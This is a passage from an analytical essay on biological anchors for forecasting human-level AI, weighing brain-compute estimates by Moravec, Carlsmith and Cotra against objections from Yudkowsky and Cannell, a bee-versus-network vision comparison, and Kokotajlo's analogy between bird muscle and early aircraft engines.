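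Using manufacturers' theoretical peak speeds instead would move two of the supercomputer dates, to 2000 for 10^13 and 2016 for 10^17. Arithmetic precision makes a larger difference. TOP500 tests supercomputers on 64-bit numbers, while the chip column uses peak speeds at lower precision: 32 bits for the Titan X, 16 for the V100 and 8 for the H100. This may not matter much for imitating a brain, since Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be adequate for modelling synapses.

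Memory is a more serious problem. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, which comes to 100 terabytes. The V100 went on sale with 16 gigabytes, about six thousand times less. Carlsmith's estimates assume that the computer has enough memory and moves data fast enough to keep its processors busy. He mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. A chip in the last column has therefore matched only an estimate of the brain's speed.

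### Why human-level AI did not follow

One explanation is that nobody knew what program to run. Moravec recalls John McCarthy making this point in the 1970s by joking that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a small test case, with only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at the highest rate Carlsmith budgets for a neuron, simulating all of them would take about 3 × 10^8 FLOP per second, which a desktop computer of 2002 could manage. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Copying a particular animal is a different task from building AI, and may be harder, but the worm shows that researchers can have ample hardware and a wiring diagram and still lack a working program.

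Another explanation is that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, gives this answer after noting that a Japanese supercomputer already exceeds the brain's estimated rate and asking, "So why don't we have AI yet?" Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

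A computer running at the brain's rate, whatever that rate is, would need 32 years to perform Cotra's lifetime of computation. Finishing in four months would require a computer about a hundred times faster. The first machine fast enough was Roadrunner in 2008 if the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, or Summit in 2018 if it performs 10^15. These dates also assume that the machine could learn from as little experience as a child does. Summit would need about eight billion years to perform the 3 × 10^34 FLOP in Cotra's medium-horizon figure for a brain-sized network.

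The training explanation fits the dates well, but only if the training requirement is higher than the 10^24 FLOP of one human lifetime. Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train its language model PaLM in 2022, and PaLM was not a human-level mind. This is consistent with Cotra's decision to raise her lifetime anchor a thousandfold.

The computation needed for training and a lack of knowledge can also both explain the same delay. Carlsmith describes training as a process that turns computation and data into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". Someone who could write the program by hand would not have to train it, so the need for a lot of training computation partly reflects how little the developers know. But researchers still have to know of a training method that works. If nobody in 2002 had one that would scale to a human-level system, a computer a thousand times faster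 than the Earth Simulator would not have helped them immediately.

Moravec's explanation was that the owners of the fastest computers used them mostly for physical simulations, for which there was no cheaper substitute. In 2004 he wrote that the supercomputers past ten trillion (10^13) operations per second were not available for robotics. The vehicles his company Seegrid was building ran on about a billion operations per second, ten thousand times fewer. Single chips costing about $10,000 reached 10^13 operations per second fourteen years after the Earth Simulator, and 10^14 twelve years after Blue Gene/L.

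This explains the years up to about 2016 well, but it does much less to explain why human-level AI did not appear soon afterwards, when university laboratories could buy chips that ran at Moravec's rate. By 2020 researchers could rent the hardware instead of buying it. At the price Alexander quotes, about 10^17 FLOP for a dollar, an hour at Carlsmith's central rate of 10^15 FLOP per second cost $36. This greatly weakens Moravec's objection to tying up a $20 million machine. He could still reply that 100 terabytes of fast memory costs far more than $10,000, so a complete computer to his specification is not yet cheap.

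The last explanation is that the brain estimates were too low. Carlsmith lists many possible reasons. For example, the branching fibres that receive a neuron's signals might do a lot of computing of their own. One study of a detailed neuron model suggests about 10^10 FLOP per second for each neuron, or 10^21 for the whole brain. But recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons suggest that about ten variables can describe their combined activity, so a program might not need to track every cell.

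A higher estimate of the brain's operation rate also delays the date when supercomputers matched it by less than one might expect. The speed of the top supercomputer rose about 3,400-fold between 2002 and 2018, or tenfold roughly every four and a half years. If Moravec's 1988 figure was a hundred times too low, that date moves only from 2002 to 2008. The supercomputer Frontier passed 10^18 operations per second in 2022, and there was still no human-level program to run on it. The speed of the largest machines could explain the whole delay up to then only if the brain's rate were above 10^18, ten times the top of Carlsmith's main range. He thinks figures that high are possible but unlikely.

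Missing knowledge and the cost of training explain more of the delay than limited access to computers or a low estimate of the brain's operation rate. Limited access matters mainly before 2016, and a low estimate can explain the whole delay only if the error was very large.

### Which version of the anchor survives

Human-level AI did not appear as soon as a computer reached the brain's estimated operation rate. Computers reached Moravec's 1988 figure in 2002 and Carlsmith's central figure in 2008. By 2018, they had reached the top of Carlsmith's main range. Anyone who still expects human-level AI to appear as soon as a computer matches the brain's rate must assume a higher rate, which few of the estimates support.

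The Moravec character in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* holds a view close to this, since he expects strong AI around the year when supercomputers reach his figure. The real Moravec made a weaker claim in his exchange with Hanson, which Carlsmith quotes: "under current circumstances, I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI". This allows for a long period of programming and experiment, which faster computers would speed up. Carlsmith also warns that his own estimates do not imply that AI as capable as the brain will arrive soon.

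The same history does not settle whether AI needs hardware of roughly the brain's speed. To show that it doesn't, someone would have to build a human-level system that runs on much slower hardware. Yudkowsky is confident that a builder with enough knowledge could do so, but the supercomputer dates are not evidence for or against his view, because they cover only machines that were fast enough and lacked a suitable program.

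Alternatively, extra computing power may make AI easier to develop without being strictly necessary. A researcher with a faster machine can try more ideas in a year, use less efficient programs and train larger models. If so, there is no reason to expect a breakthrough in the year a computer first reaches 10^13 or 10^15 operations per second. Progress would quicken as more researchers got access to more computation. A forecaster would have to estimate how much computation can make up for a given lack of knowledge, which can't be determined from the brain's operation rate alone.

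## Whether brains and machines use computation in comparable ways

Yudkowsky's main objection would stand even if neuroscientists could measure the brain's operation rate exactly. He writes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Engineers could already generate that much power in the nineteenth century. The brain's power consumption doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive because brains and chips use power so differently. A neuron uses energy to pump ions back out through its membrane after each spike, while a chip uses it to switch transistors. Yudkowsky expects the first AGI's use of computation to differ from the brain's just as much, and concludes that the brain's operation rate is no better a guide than its wattage.

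Most people find the energy forecast absurd and the computation forecast reasonable. Yudkowsky attributes this to ignorance. People know roughly how brains and chips use energy, so they can see the mismatch, but nobody knows in detail how a brain turns operations into thought, or how the first AGI will. He writes that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He thinks anyone who learned the details would find the two so different that the comparison would look futile, and that forecasters should allow for this in advance.

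The 20-watt example shows that a forecaster can't pick just any resource that brains consume and wait for machines to have as much of it. But it doesn't show that every resource is equally uninformative, because that would require computation to be as loosely connected to what a machine can do as electricity is.

### Whether computation is a better guide than energy

Electricity makes a computer more capable only by powering computation. A 20-watt chip made today can do far more than a 20-watt chip from 1990 because it performs many thousands of times more operations per second. If we already know how many operations two chips perform, we learn almost nothing more about their abilities from their power consumption.

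Better methods also let the same amount of computation do more. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that a 2019 network needed 44 times less training computation than a 2012 network to recognise images equally well. Cotra relied on their study, which she describes in a passage reprinted on Astral Codex Ten. The ability gained from each FLOP therefore isn't fixed, but researchers can measure how it changes and include the trend in a forecast.

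A single brain's energy use hardly varies with mental effort. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) describes a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, who concluded that effortful, goal-directed tasks use only 5% more energy than rest. Much of the brain's energy goes on sending signals, and the usual estimates of its computation count those same signals, so a count of operations would probably distinguish hard mental work from rest just as poorly.

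In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky says a forecast based on power consumption would interest him under five conditions. Analysts would have to be able to exclude wasted power. AI performance would have to improve steadily as useful power increased. Machines would have to be coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's consumption just as they began to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition, and they should have shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power. There would also have to be no better measure, but Karnofsky thinks computation is better because he would expect extra power to help mainly by allowing more computation.

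Events since 2020 support part of this answer. In 2026, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the improvement in AI "really has come from compute". So more operations make a machine more capable. But a forecaster who starts from the brain also needs a conversion rate, the number of machine operations that do the work of one brain operation. Karnofsky has only a general reason to expect the two to be fairly close, which is that he thinks scientists are more likely to match the brain's use of computation, which depends on software, than its use of power, which depends on hardware.

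One reader argued in the comments that evolution and human researchers search for intelligent designs in such different ways that anyone who uses one to predict the other must first show that they are connected. Another replied that they are already connected, because researchers know about brains and copy them. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is partly an attempt to reverse-engineer the brain. This is a good reply for neural networks, but it gives no reason to expect the same conversion rate for an AI design that doesn't draw on neuroscience.

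### Why a mind might need less computation than a brain

Yudkowsky thinks a mind could run on fewer operations than a brain, partly because serial operations can do more than the same number of parallel ones. In one second, a machine that performs 1,000 operations one after another can imitate a machine that performs all 1,000 at once. The reverse often fails, because a later step may need the result of an earlier one.

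Neurons are slow, so neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything a brain does in the time it takes to perceive something must involve at most about 100 sequential steps. Yudkowsky compares this to building a spreadsheet on a computer that runs at 100 steps per second. The builder might need a billion processors to look up enough stored answers in time, but that wouldn't mean spreadsheets inherently require that much computing power.

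He argues similarly that exact hardware can easily imitate noisy hardware, while a noisy brain has great trouble being exact. Arithmetic is an extreme example. Eleni Shor, who compared honeybees with vision software as an intern at Open Philanthropy, notes that a computer can add two six-digit numbers with one FLOP. A person takes a couple of seconds, or about 2 × 10^15 FLOP at Carlsmith's central rate. Shor adds that this comparison is not useful for forecasting, because evolution never selected brains for arithmetic.

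Both advantages are real, but today's AI systems use little of either. Neural networks run on chips that do thousands of multiplications at once, and developers choose low-precision numbers because they make computation more efficient. The serial and precision arguments are strongest if AGI is a very different kind of program. If it is a large neural network, its operations will look much more like the brain's than Yudkowsky's spreadsheet suggests.

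Yudkowsky's remaining argument comes from thermodynamics. Brains have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre to be ready for the next spike. He says this makes the brain's computation about half a million times less efficient than the physical limit at its temperature. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main fuel, is close to 100% efficient, but it is over 1.5 billion years old and every cell's metabolism depends on it. Neurons are younger and much less refined, and the brain's "software" for general intelligence is younger still. He infers that this software can't be even 1% efficient.

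Carlsmith's figures give a gap of similar size, since his ceiling for a brain at the physical limit is roughly a million times his central rate. But this is a gap in energy per operation, and Yudkowsky needs a conclusion about the number of operations. A brain could waste energy on every spike and still use close to the fewest spikes needed for the task. Yudkowsky also infers a lot from the brain's energy use, which is odd after arguing that energy is a hopeless guide to computation. His argument is left with a general expectation that evolution does recent, complicated things badly, which is plausible but doesn't supply a number.

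Karnofsky reads the 1% remark as a prediction that AGI software will be well over 100 times as efficient as the brain's. He wouldn't bet on that for AGI built in the coming decades, whatever may be possible in principle. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't quite require that prediction. He is confident about what a sufficiently knowledgeable builder could do, but he says the first people to build AGI might use either more or less hardware than a brain.

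### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be with the same energy, cooling and experience. He starts with the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit. A switch running at that minimum would give the wrong answer half the time, so Cannell allows 0.1 to 1 electronvolts for a usable switch, about 5 to 50 times the minimum, depending on how reliable it has to be.

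Cannell then estimates how much power the brain's main tasks should need. Sending signals along all its nerve fibres takes 0.1 to 1 watt. Each synapse in effect multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection. Cannell thinks the more precise synapses do this to about eight bits, which requires around 100,000 charged particles because each particle is unreliable and the result is encoded only in their total. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, all the synapses need another 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, half of Yudkowsky's figure, and concludes that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size.

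This figure and Yudkowsky's gap of half a million can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. In Cannell's calculation, a synapse uses 100,000 particles at about five times the minimum energy each, so one synaptic operation uses about half a million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Cannell and Yudkowsky can agree on how much energy a synapse uses and still disagree about whether another device could do its job with far less. Cannell argues that a digital circuit would hardly use less energy at eight bits. One critic in the debate that followed asked why thinking should require so many redundant ions and molecules.

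An admirer of the post who couldn't judge its physics announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. Readers found faults, and one corrected how Cannell related a brain's temperature to its size. Cannell replied that his main conclusions hardly depended on it.

The physics matters less for biological anchors than the argument about it might suggest, because an AI developer can give a system thousands of times as much power as a brain uses. A machine can therefore be far less energy-efficient than a brain and still perform as many operations. Cannell also says that he doesn't directly address the efficiency of the brain's software. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubted that efficient hardware would come first, and thought the first step was finding algorithms with abilities similar to the brain's.

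Cannell's answer to the serial argument is more relevant. A computer has to fetch data as well as process it, and fetching takes longer as the memory gets bigger. He calculates that a purely serial computer ten centimetres across could manage only a few billion operations per second on programs that keep jumping around in memory, however small its transistors. A fully parallel computer of the same size could in principle manage about 16 orders of magnitude more. Running faster also takes more power, so a brain-like machine that uses 10 watts at a thousand steps per second would use 10 megawatts at a billion. He thinks the brain is slow because running a huge memory slowly is a good use of a fixed amount of energy.

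This weakens the serial argument without refuting it. Yudkowsky is discussing how many operations a task needs, while Cannell is discussing how fast a physical machine can carry them out. A serial program might need far fewer operations and still be slow on real hardware. Cannell also treats the brain's 100 steps as a sign of efficiency, since it would be hard to recognise a scene in fewer. But a circuit can save steps by doing many more operations in parallel, so it can finish in few steps and still waste many operations.

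His best evidence that brains and machines compute in similar ways comes from vision. The early layers of neural networks trained on natural images typically learn to detect the same simple features as the first visual area of the human cortex. Yudkowsky predicted that learning the details of both systems would reveal enormous differences, but here the details were alike. However, some of the earliest successful networks of this kind were models of that area, so the resemblance is partly by design. It also covers only the first stage of seeing, which is very different from reasoning or planning.

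If Cannell is right, AI could arrive sooner than Cotra expected. He estimates that developers could train a brain-sized model on about a thousand graphics processors in a month or less, for about $1 million. At his rate of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second per processor, a month of this training would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to Cotra's unadjusted lifetime anchor. But his estimate depends on a condition, "If we only knew the remaining secrets of the brain today". Yudkowsky could accept that conditional claim without changing his position, because he thinks AI developers lack those secrets.

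### Bees, spiders and the visual cortex

In the 1988 dialogue, the Moravec character suggests that engineers with as much computing power as a brain shouldn't have much trouble arranging it into a mind, because evolution did so without any foresight. Yudkowsky replies that, if so, the supercomputers of the day should be doing better at matching the agility and vision of spiders. He gives no figures, but a rough calculation supports him. Dividing Moravec's 10^13 operations per second for the human brain among 100 billion neurons gives 100 per neuron, or about 10^8 for a bee's million neurons. The fastest supercomputers of 1988 were at least ten times faster than that, and nobody had programmed one to behave like a bee.

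By 2020 Cotra was claiming that vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of computation. To check this, Shor chose few-shot image classification, in which the animal or program sorts new pictures into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. It is among the hardest tasks that bees can do, and machine-learning researchers have standard tests for it.

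Her data on bees came from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Each bee flew into a maze and saw a sample picture at the entrance. Further in, it faced four pictures, each with a tube beside it, and only the tube next to the matching picture led to sugar water. During three days of training, the matching picture was always identical to the sample, and each bee received about 80 rewards. The researchers then tested the bees with new pictures that matched the sample only by category, such as star-shaped flowers or landscapes. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, where guessing would have given 25%.

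Shor used a 2019 network by Lee and colleagues as the machine. It was the least accurate on the list of published results she used, and so the closest to the bees in accuracy. She estimated how much computation it used from a similar network with a known figure. For the bee, she applied Carlsmith's method to a million neurons and a billion synapses and got about 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP per second. She counted only a third of this because a third of the neurons are in the mushroom bodies, which handle much of a bee's learning and visual processing. She assumed that each choice took five seconds.

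| | Honeybees | Vision network |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Four categories | Five categories |
| Accuracy | About 60%, or an estimated 55% with five categories | 72.8% |
| Picture size | About 20 × 20 pixels, as the bee sees it | 32 × 32 pixels |
| Computation per picture | 2 × 10^10 FLOP | 2 × 10^7 FLOP |

The network did somewhat better than the bees with a thousandth of the computation. Shor took this as broad support for the anchors method, since Carlsmith's estimate for the brain is uncertain by about two orders of magnitude in either direction. A factor of a thousand is only loose agreement, but if brains and machines used computation as differently as they use energy, there would be no particular reason to expect the two figures to be even this close.

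The size of the gap depends heavily on her assumptions. The five seconds is a guess that she calls somewhat arbitrary. If a bee decides in half a second, the gap shrinks to a factor of a hundred. The share of the brain at work matters even more. Carlsmith guessed that people use between 0.3% and 10% of their visual cortex for the kind of recognition image classifiers do. If a bee uses only 0.3% of its mushroom bodies, its figure falls to 6 × 10^7 FLOP, three times the network's. Shor, who also accounted for the bees' lower accuracy, put the gap in that case at a factor of about ten. However, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed her to evidence that small animals see faster changes than large ones. This suggests that bee neurons fire more often than she had assumed and use more computation, which would widen the gap.

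Comparing a whole animal to a specialised program is also a problem. Lee and colleagues trained their network only for this test, while a bee uses its eyes to fly, forage and find its way home. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that we should expect the specialist to be more efficient, regardless of how brains and machines compare in general. The bees hadn't trained for the task, since they were rewarded for finding identical pictures. They also learn new tasks from far fewer examples than the network needed in training.

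A later computer model suggests that bees may need less computation because they move. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* reports that a bee's movements in flight shape the signals that reach its brain and make patterns easier to recognise. According to The Debrief, the model's simulated neurons were exposed to tens of thousands of changing image patches. Some came to respond to angled bars or to edges moving in a particular direction, and only a few neurons were active at any time. The university concludes that robots could gather information through movement instead of relying on massive computing power. Peer reviewers, however, asked the researchers to tone down their main conclusions until they had ruled out other plausible circuits. If the model is right, a bee scanning a picture for several seconds and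 a network processing one still image are doing different tasks, so the ratio of their computation is less meaningful than it looks.

Carlsmith estimated the brain's computation by scaling up an image classifier, and the resulting range largely overlaps with the one he got by counting synapses and spikes. If networks needed a million times more computation than the visual cortex to recognise a picture, or a million times less, the two ranges would hardly overlap. This is mild evidence that the conversion rate between brain and machine computation in vision isn't wildly far from one, though both ranges are at least four orders of magnitude wide and the scaled-up one depends on his guess about the cortex.

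Brains and machines can also be compared by how much data they need to learn. *Brain Efficiency* discusses ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million labelled photographs. By 2021 a network with about 100 labelled examples per category could match a trained human expert. A person would need about 40 hours to look through that many pictures once, and the network went through them several times. In Go, AlphaGo reached champion level after about 400,000 games, roughly ten times as many as a professional plays in ten years of training. The gap is much larger in language, where Cannell reads the published trends as implying that a model like GPT-3 would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to reach human performance, although people also learn what words mean by seeing and handling things.

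These results put the conversion rate for recognising pictures within a few orders of magnitude of one. Nobody could put such bounds on a rate for energy without first working out what each machine does with it. But these results come from tasks that machines had already mastered, so a forecaster has to assume that a similar rate will hold for abilities nobody has compared in this way, such as research or long-term planning.

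### The 2.5 orders of magnitude

Cotra had to choose a rate for converting the brain's computation into a machine's. As Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2022, it is unclear whether neural networks use computation more or less effectively than the brain. Cotra assumed they use it less effectively and allowed them ten times as much, based on how sophisticated the designs of 2020 seemed.

David Schneider-Joseph questioned this step in 2026, in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*. He quotes Cotra as estimating that human designs are about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. That is a factor of about 300, much more than the factor of ten in her central figure. Her reference points included how much worse a dialysis machine is than a kidney, how much better a solar panel is than a leaf, and how many FLOP per watt a V100 chip delivers. Schneider-Joseph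 objects that most of these have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given almost the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Alexander hadn't heard the point before and wondered whether everyone had missed it.

The date matters because Cotra's model starts from the compute that training would require with 2020 methods, then applies her rate of algorithmic progress from that year on. She can't set that starting point with an allowance that would have been the same in 2000 or 2040.

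The V100 is a particularly weak guide to how much computation a mind needs. At Carlsmith's central rate, the brain performs about 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. A V100 draws about 300 watts and performs about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, so the brain is roughly 150 times (2.2 orders of magnitude) more energy-efficient. This ratio is close to the figure Schneider-Joseph quotes, but it compares the energy used per operation, so using it to estimate the number of operations a mind needs repeats the mistake in Yudkowsky's 20-watt example.

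The choice has a large effect on the forecast. In Cotra's formula for a brain-sized network, a tenfold increase in the model's operation rate raises total training compute about sixtyfold. Taken at face value, Shor's result for bees suggests that a model needs a thousandth of the brain's rate. That rate is four orders of magnitude below Cotra's assumption and would reduce total training compute by about seven orders of magnitude.

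When Shor put her lower figure into Cotra's model and changed nothing else, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035. She didn't trust the bee comparison enough to accept the whole change, so she suggested 2045. Shah also thought the comparison favoured the network too much. His "wild" guess was that a transformative model would use 20 times less computation than a person, which he thought would probably also move the date to about 2045.

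## Birds and powered aircraft

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) partly defends biological anchors by using the precedent of powered flight. Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that people learned to fly when their engines reached about the same power-to-weight ratio as bird muscle, even though much about birds was still a mystery. The ratio for bird muscle seems to give roughly the right date for the first powered flight, although aeroplanes use propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping.

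His essay includes a dialogue in which Shorty expects a breakthrough soon and Longs doubts it. They argue once about AI and once about flight in the late nineteenth century. Longs points out that nobody can explain how birds soar for miles without flapping or steer without crashing, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. Shorty answers that the key variables are the engine's power and weight, and that once engines outperform bird muscle, working out the details shouldn't take more than a few years. In the AI version, the key variables are a neural network's size and training time, and the milestone is a network as large as a human brain, trained for a human lifetime, which is close to Cotra's lifetime anchor.

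Kokotajlo mainly wants to discredit the common argument that AI will arrive late because the brain has some important property nobody knows how to reproduce. He thinks brains would be complex, mysterious and efficient even if a simple network ten times larger could do the same work. A larger brain uses more energy and makes birth harder, and a longer childhood gives an animal more chances to die before it breeds. Natural selection therefore favours clever ways to reduce brain size and learning time, which an engineer with plenty of hardware can do without. A critic has to show both that AI needs the missing property and that researchers won't find it soon after they have large enough networks and enough training time.

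Yudkowsky could accept all of this, since he doesn't think engineers need to copy the brain and he expected AI sooner than Cotra did. But the bird comparison counts against his claim that brains and machines work too differently for brains to help forecast AI. Wings and propellers also work very differently, so if bird muscle was still a good guide to the date of flight, a difference in mechanism alone doesn't make a biological figure useless.

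### Kokotajlo's engine data

Kokotajlo says he picked the power-to-weight ratio by intuition, before he had any data. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines, mostly from before 1910. The resulting graph shows the ratio rising over time, with powered flight beginning at about the point where engines match birds.

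Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines. Kokotajlo thinks the engines with data are representative, because somebody would probably have mentioned an engine that was much better than its rivals. For most steam engines, Nanjajjar found only the weight of the whole railway locomotive. Kokotajlo guesses that the engine was only half of that weight, which would double the power-to-weight ratio, though he checked that the two best steam engines on the graph need no correction. His figure for birds comes from one species, but he says the graph would look basically the same if the average bird's muscles were twice or half as powerful.

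Even after the correction, locomotives are a poor guide to how light a steam engine could be. Their builders had little reason to save weight, since a heavy locomotive grips the rails better. The few steam engines that inventors built for flight matter most for estimating the date of powered flight.

Kokotajlo counts his guess about the key variable as a successful prediction. He made it before collecting the data, but more than a century after the Wrights flew. Unlike an engineer in 1880, he knew that flight had arrived in the age of the petrol engine.

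### Engines built for flight

According to *1903 Engine*, the engine in the Wright Flyer produced 12 horsepower and weighed 180 pounds, or 81.6 kilograms. One horsepower is about 746 watts, so its power-to-weight ratio was:

12 × 746 watts ÷ 81.6 kg ≈ 110 watts per kilogram

If this is close to the figure for bird muscle, as Kokotajlo found, flight muscles also deliver about 100 watts per kilogram. The comparison can't be exact, because muscles produce much more power in a short burst than over several hours.

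The Wrights' engine was far from the best of its day. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, was building a rival aircraft with US Army money. His assistant Charles Manly rebuilt an engine by Stephen Balzer to produce 52 horsepower. Accounts of its weight range from 120 to 136 pounds, so it produced 630 to 710 watts per kilogram, about six times as much as the Wrights' engine.

Inventors had also built light steam engines well before 1903. The French engineer Clément Ader left the ground in 1890 in a bat-winged machine called the Éole. It rose about 20 centimetres and covered about 50 metres, but he could not control it. Its engine is usually listed at 20 horsepower and 51 kilograms, or about 290 watts per kilogram. The ratio is lower if the weight includes everything a steam engine needs, such as its boiler and water.

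Hiram Maxim tried steam on a much larger scale. In 1894 he ran his aircraft along rails, and it pulled upwards hard enough to break a guard rail that was holding it down. It had about 360 horsepower and weighed about three and a half tons. That is 75 watts per kilogram for the whole aircraft, so the ratio for the engines alone must have been considerably higher.

| Engine | Power | Weight | Watts per kg | Result |
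|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ader, steam, 1890 | 20 hp | About 51 kg | About 290 | One uncontrolled hop of about 50 metres |
| Langley, petrol, 1903 | 52 hp | 54 to 62 kg | 630 to 710 | Two crashes at launch |
| Wright, petrol, 1903 | 12 hp | 82 kg | 110 | Four flights, the longest 59 seconds |
| Wright "Vertical Four", petrol, in service by 1908 | 35 hp | 82 kg | 320 | Demonstration and routine flights |

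The last row uses figures from Centennial of Flight's *In Depth*. The Wrights roughly tripled their engines' power-to-weight ratio within about five years. At that rate, a twofold error in the figure for bird muscle moves the date of parity by only a few years. The choice of which engines to count moves it more. On Ader's figures, engines passed 100 watts per kilogram by 1890, thirteen years before the Wrights flew.

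### Power and control

The Wrights regarded the engine as secondary and saw control as the basic difficulty, according to Leonard Hobbs in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971). They began with gliders, which needed no engine because gravity supplied the power, and later used a wind tunnel to find good wing shapes. In a 1901 lecture, Wilbur Wright said that several builders had already made motors weighing 9 pounds per horsepower, half the weight he could accept. That is about 180 watts per kilogram, well above the power-to-weight ratio of the engine the brothers eventually flew. The true figure may have been lower, because makers of the period rarely tested the power they advertised.

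The Wright brothers started designing their engine shortly before Christmas 1902. They asked manufacturers for one but started building their own without waiting for replies. They had a small machine shop with one employee, and their bicycle business earned them an average of at most $3,000 a year. Hobbs says they had an engine running after about two months. They had hoped for 8 horsepower, and with stronger valve springs it reached nearly 16. They had spent much longer learning to fly. Abbott (1928), in *Relations between Wright Brothers and Smithsonian*, lists several years of gliding among their achievements.

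Langley, by contrast, ordered an engine in December 1898, and Manly delivered the finished version in March 1903. Langley's unmanned models had flown well, including a steam-powered one that stayed up for 90 seconds in 1896. But the full-sized aircraft was much too fragile, and Manly, who was also the pilot, had no flying experience. The aircraft crashed into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights succeeded.

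A later trial suggests that Langley's aircraft needed stronger wings more than it needed power. The aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss tested it again in 1914. He was fighting the Wrights' patent, which gave him an interest in showing that it could fly. *The Wright Smithsonian Controversy* reports that the old engine produced only two-thirds of its original power. Curtiss had replaced the flimsy hollow ribs with solid wood and reshaped the propellers. This time the wings fluttered only a little, and the aircraft managed short hops.

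Kokotajlo accepts the usual story that the Wrights won through insight and experiment as an explanation of who invented flight, but thinks engine power determined the decade in which it happened. The Langley comparison fits his view of who invented it. Both teams had enough power in 1903, and the Wrights won with the weaker engine because they had a sound aircraft and knew how to control it.

The evidence for the second half is more mixed. Félix du Temple's steam-powered monoplane briefly left the ground in 1874, though only after a run down a ramp. Ader and Maxim had light engines and got off the ground, or nearly did, without a ramp. Flight in the 1900s also didn't depend on the Wrights alone. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in public near Paris in 1906, in an awkward aircraft with about four times the Flyer's horsepower. But the thirteen years between Ader's hop and the Wrights' flights are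 longer than Shorty's "few years", and for most of that time inventors lacked the necessary knowledge. Engine power gives a fair estimate of when flight became possible, but it doesn't explain why the Wrights flew in 1903 rather than 1893.

A compute anchor is meant to estimate the decade, and Cotra's date doesn't depend on which laboratory gets there first. An error of thirteen years would also be small compared with her own uncertainty, since she allowed nearly seventy years between a 10% and an 80% chance. But it is hard to apply a similar delay to AI, because the resulting date depends on where the delay starts. Google's PaLM passed Cotra's unadjusted lifetime figure in 2022, so a thirteen-year delay from then would end in 2035. If the delay started instead with the first supercomputer to reach Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain, it would have ended in 2015.

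The Wrights could also learn control by gliding before they had an engine. This helped keep the delay short, because they had much of the missing knowledge by the time they needed power. AI researchers can test ideas on small models, but they can't be sure that everything they need to learn will show up at that scale.

### What flight requires

Power-to-weight ratio was a good variable to choose because physics connects it directly to flight. To fly level, an aircraft needs lift equal to its weight and enough thrust to overcome drag. Power is thrust multiplied by speed, so, leaving out losses in the propeller:

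power needed = weight × speed ÷ lift-to-drag ratio

An aircraft with a mass of 300 kilograms weighs about 2,940 newtons. If it flies at 10 metres per second and produces ten times as much lift as drag, it needs about 2,940 watts of power, or 4 horsepower. A better wing that doubles the lift-to-drag ratio halves the power needed. Engineers can therefore reach the same goal with a stronger engine or a better design.

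With enough knowledge, people can design aircraft that need far less power per kilogram than a bird's muscles provide. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle, even at its peak, has about a tenth of the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. He takes this as a sign that the first aircraft engines may also have been the first engines much better than pedalling. But in 1979 a cyclist pedalled the Gossamer Albatross, a very light and slow aircraft, across the English Channel. Its designers had much better materials than the Wrights and about 75 years more experience.

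This supports Yudkowsky's view that a builder who understood minds could make one with less computation than a brain uses. It also shows how a threshold can help a forecaster even if it is not the minimum. Bird muscle roughly matched what the Wrights needed with the wings they could design, although later designers needed much less.

No such formula connects computation to intelligence. Researchers can measure how a network's performance improves with size and training time, but they don't know what level of performance amounts to a human-level mind. Kokotajlo deliberately leaves "size" and "training time" undefined, and says he could be persuaded that his milestone is further away than it seems. Leaving the terms undefined is fair in a short essay, but in the flight example he could name both the variable and its value. For AI, the compute requirement for a brain-sized network differs by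 ten orders of magnitude depending on whether the training time is one human lifetime or Cotra's medium-horizon figure.

Kokotajlo also thinks a large surplus of power would make the design problem easier. He imagines that an engine a hundred times more powerful for its weight would let people fly in very crude machines, such as a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity does not keep such a craft upright. The mistake doesn't refute his general point, but it is awkward that his crude machine fails on stability, the kind of problem the Wrights thought mattered most.

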